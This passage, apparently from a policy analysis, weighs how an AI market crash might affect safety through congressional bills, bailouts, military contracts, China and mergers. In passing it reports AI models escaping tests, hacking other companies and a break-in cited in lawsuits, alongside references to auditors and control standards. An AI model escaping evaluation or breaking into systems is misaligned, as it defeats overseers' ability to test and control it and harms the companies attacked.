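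| 29 October | House Democrats oppose bailouts for AI companies | AI debt and high share prices |
| 19 November | Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act publish an outline | Models that escape tests and hack other companies |

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports Subramanyam's request. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compares the situation to Congress's failure to regulate social media. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, and Common Cause argue that the companies' voluntary transparency will fall short without binding federal standards.

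Four of the six actions came before Nvidia's shares peaked. So did a House campaign for AI rules that cited cyberattacks and national security (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026) and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban AI "superintelligence" (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October, before the worst of the November falls, Hashim said the policy window "feels wide open".

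The sell-off had begun by the time the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, but they did not mention it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests, and her co-sponsor Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Falling shares may have made some lawmakers bolder without their saying so, but most of the pressure for safety rules came before the sell-off, and lawmakers had no obvious motive to hide a concern about the market.

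### What the sell-off added

The October resolution is the clearest political response to the market. Its lead sponsors were Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. Casar (2026) compares AI with the internet boom. According to the resolution, one AI company is worth about 16 percent of America's yearly output, while the leading technology company of the 1990s never reached 6 percent. AI companies also owe trillions of dollars, much of it to private lenders who disclose little.

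The sponsors of a Democratic resolution against an AI bailout want failing AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and federal help to go to workers and pensioners. They also want new transparency rules to prevent future bubbles, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). They did not propose testing AI models or limiting their capabilities. This seems to repeat the pattern of earlier crashes, in which market losses led to proposals about money, and safety proposals came after accidents.

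Ellen can take some encouragement from the groups that endorsed the resolution, which are a small version of the alliance she wants, although they came together over bailouts. They include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, along with a teachers' union and groups that campaign against unfair lending.

Data-centre costs have created a separate source of opposition. Morgan Harper of the American Economic Liberties Project, which endorsed the resolution, complained that Americans already pay for AI through higher power bills. Croucher cites research that data centres raise electricity prices more for households than for businesses. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. These votes may slow construction, but they don't require anyone to test models. If a crash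 stopped construction, this opposition would probably weaken.

There is also a scandal, as there was after the internet crash. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Senators have begun to discuss subpoenas for Nvidia's board. Enron's false accounts led to a new accounting law, so the most likely results here are tighter export controls and disclosure rules.

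### The bills before Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards |
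| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model; independent organisations check them |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government testers work inside companies; developers are liable for unintended harm their models do to others |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models may improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to banning fully automated AI research. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face them until the summer of 2028.

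None of the three would override stricter state laws. But in June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The change is good evidence that the industry lost ground during 2026, but not that the sell-off was the cause. The break-ins, the employees' warnings and the Democrats' victory in the November elections all happened in the same six months. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act had already narrowed the override to three specific functions.

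A slump could weaken such laws by accident. That earlier version counted a company as a large developer if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A developer that cut its spending would keep its duties for a while, but could eventually fall below the spending threshold while still owning a powerful model. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this.

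Passage is far from certain. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers, but most Senate bills need 60 votes and the president can veto them. In a September post, Donald Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and claimed that China would do nothing to hold back its own AI.

For now the White House relies on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the September agreement on independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a form of self-regulation. On 3 December officials and company leaders set a 31 December deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, though the agreement remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety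 Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also set January dates for standards on controlling their models and for board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A crash would be a hard test of these promises, because a company that needs to save money can drop a voluntary audit without breaking any law.

### Military contracts, bailouts and China

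After a crash, governments could become the developers' most reliable customers. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, predicts that American companies would lay off staff, raise prices and seek more defence and national security work. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The article assumes that language models were reaching a plateau, which they were not, but its prediction about contracts depends only on private money running short.

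Military customers could improve safety, since an army has good reason to want systems that obey orders and don't fail. But they keep test results secret, so outside researchers would learn less. A developer that needs the contract would also find it hard to refuse a use it considers dangerous.

Trump is also interested in buying government stakes in AI companies, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), a conservative magazine article that opposes the idea as a concentration of power in Washington. The government bought 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Baker says Trump then steered public contracts to the company. A government that owned part of an AI developer would profit when the developer grew, which would give it a reason to regulate lightly.

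But a government that rescues a company can set conditions, as DARPA did when it resumed paying for speech research. A rescue that required a developer to host government testers could have a similarly lasting effect, and the developer would find it hard to refuse.

The sponsors of the October resolution would rule out rescues. According to *‘Let Them Fail’* (Manríquez, 2026), it is now House Resolution 1642, its backers will be in the majority in January, and Waters is expected to chair the Financial Services Committee. Refusing bailouts is fair to taxpayers, but it leaves a safety problem. A bankrupt developer's models are among its most valuable assets, and its creditors will want the highest price for them. Without a rule about who may buy a powerful model, the winning bidder could be a company with weaker precautions.

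Chatham House expects China to gain from an American crash. Chinese developers draw on state money as well as private investment, and they offer cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. They could win customers in developing countries that American companies could no longer afford to serve. National rules would then diverge further, with Western governments concentrating on military uses and China on civilian ones.

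The danger to safety comes mostly from how Washington responds. If American leaders saw China catching up, they might reject limits on their own companies, as Trump's September post suggests. Trump and Xi Jinping reported in November that they had agreed AI needs some joint guardrails. That agreement would matter more after a crash than before it, but neither government has published any details.

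### Mergers among developers

A failing AI developer would probably find a buyer. One commenter on Ellen's post thought Microsoft might absorb OpenAI, and Ellen agreed that OpenAI would shrink or sell itself rather than disappear. Others expected Google to survive on its own money and Anthropic to turn to Amazon. Anthropic needs a backer less since its share sale. Ellen thinks one large failure would spread, because investors throughout the industry rely on the same story about future profits.

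Mergers could help safety by leaving fewer companies in the race and fewer for a regulator to watch. A rich buyer would also be better able to pay court-ordered damages than a start-up close to bankruptcy.

Buyers of AI companies want products, customers and engineers, and they may have no use for a safety team that duplicates their own. Some researchers would leave and start new companies using cheap chips. Competition authorities can block a merger that would raise prices, but their usual criteria don't cover safety, so they would struggle to make a buyer keep the safety testing staff.

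A merger can also remove a company that might have held a developer to account. Baker reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face before Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since brought a case that cites the same break-in and argues that OpenAI is developing a dangerous product without enough safeguards. Baker, who says he doesn't know the law well enough to judge the case, compares it to stopping a drunk driver before a serious crash. A court could impose limits on OpenAI whether its shares were rising or falling.

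Without a law, mergers alone probably wouldn't make developers more careful, any more than they did Britain's railways.

| Route from a crash to safety | Likely direction | What would change it | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Helps somewhat | Funding returns before surplus chips wear out | Mostly reasoning; earlier gluts of fibre | Medium |
| Pressure for profits | Harms slightly | Investors or customers insist on testing | Airlines and injury studies | Low to medium |
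| Competition | Unclear | Survivors have plenty of cash, or very little | Microsoft in 2002; studies of firms short of money | Low |
| Regulation | Helps financial rules, does little for safety rules | More AI accidents while the industry is weak | Earlier crash laws; lawmakers' stated reasons in 2026 | Medium |
| Government support | Harms by default | Rescues and contracts that require outside testing | Intel stake; DARPA's speech research | Low |
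| Gains for China | Harms | An agreement between the United States and China | One forecast from 2025 | Low |
| Mergers | Unclear | Buyers keep safety staff, or a law makes them | British railways; Hugging Face | Low |
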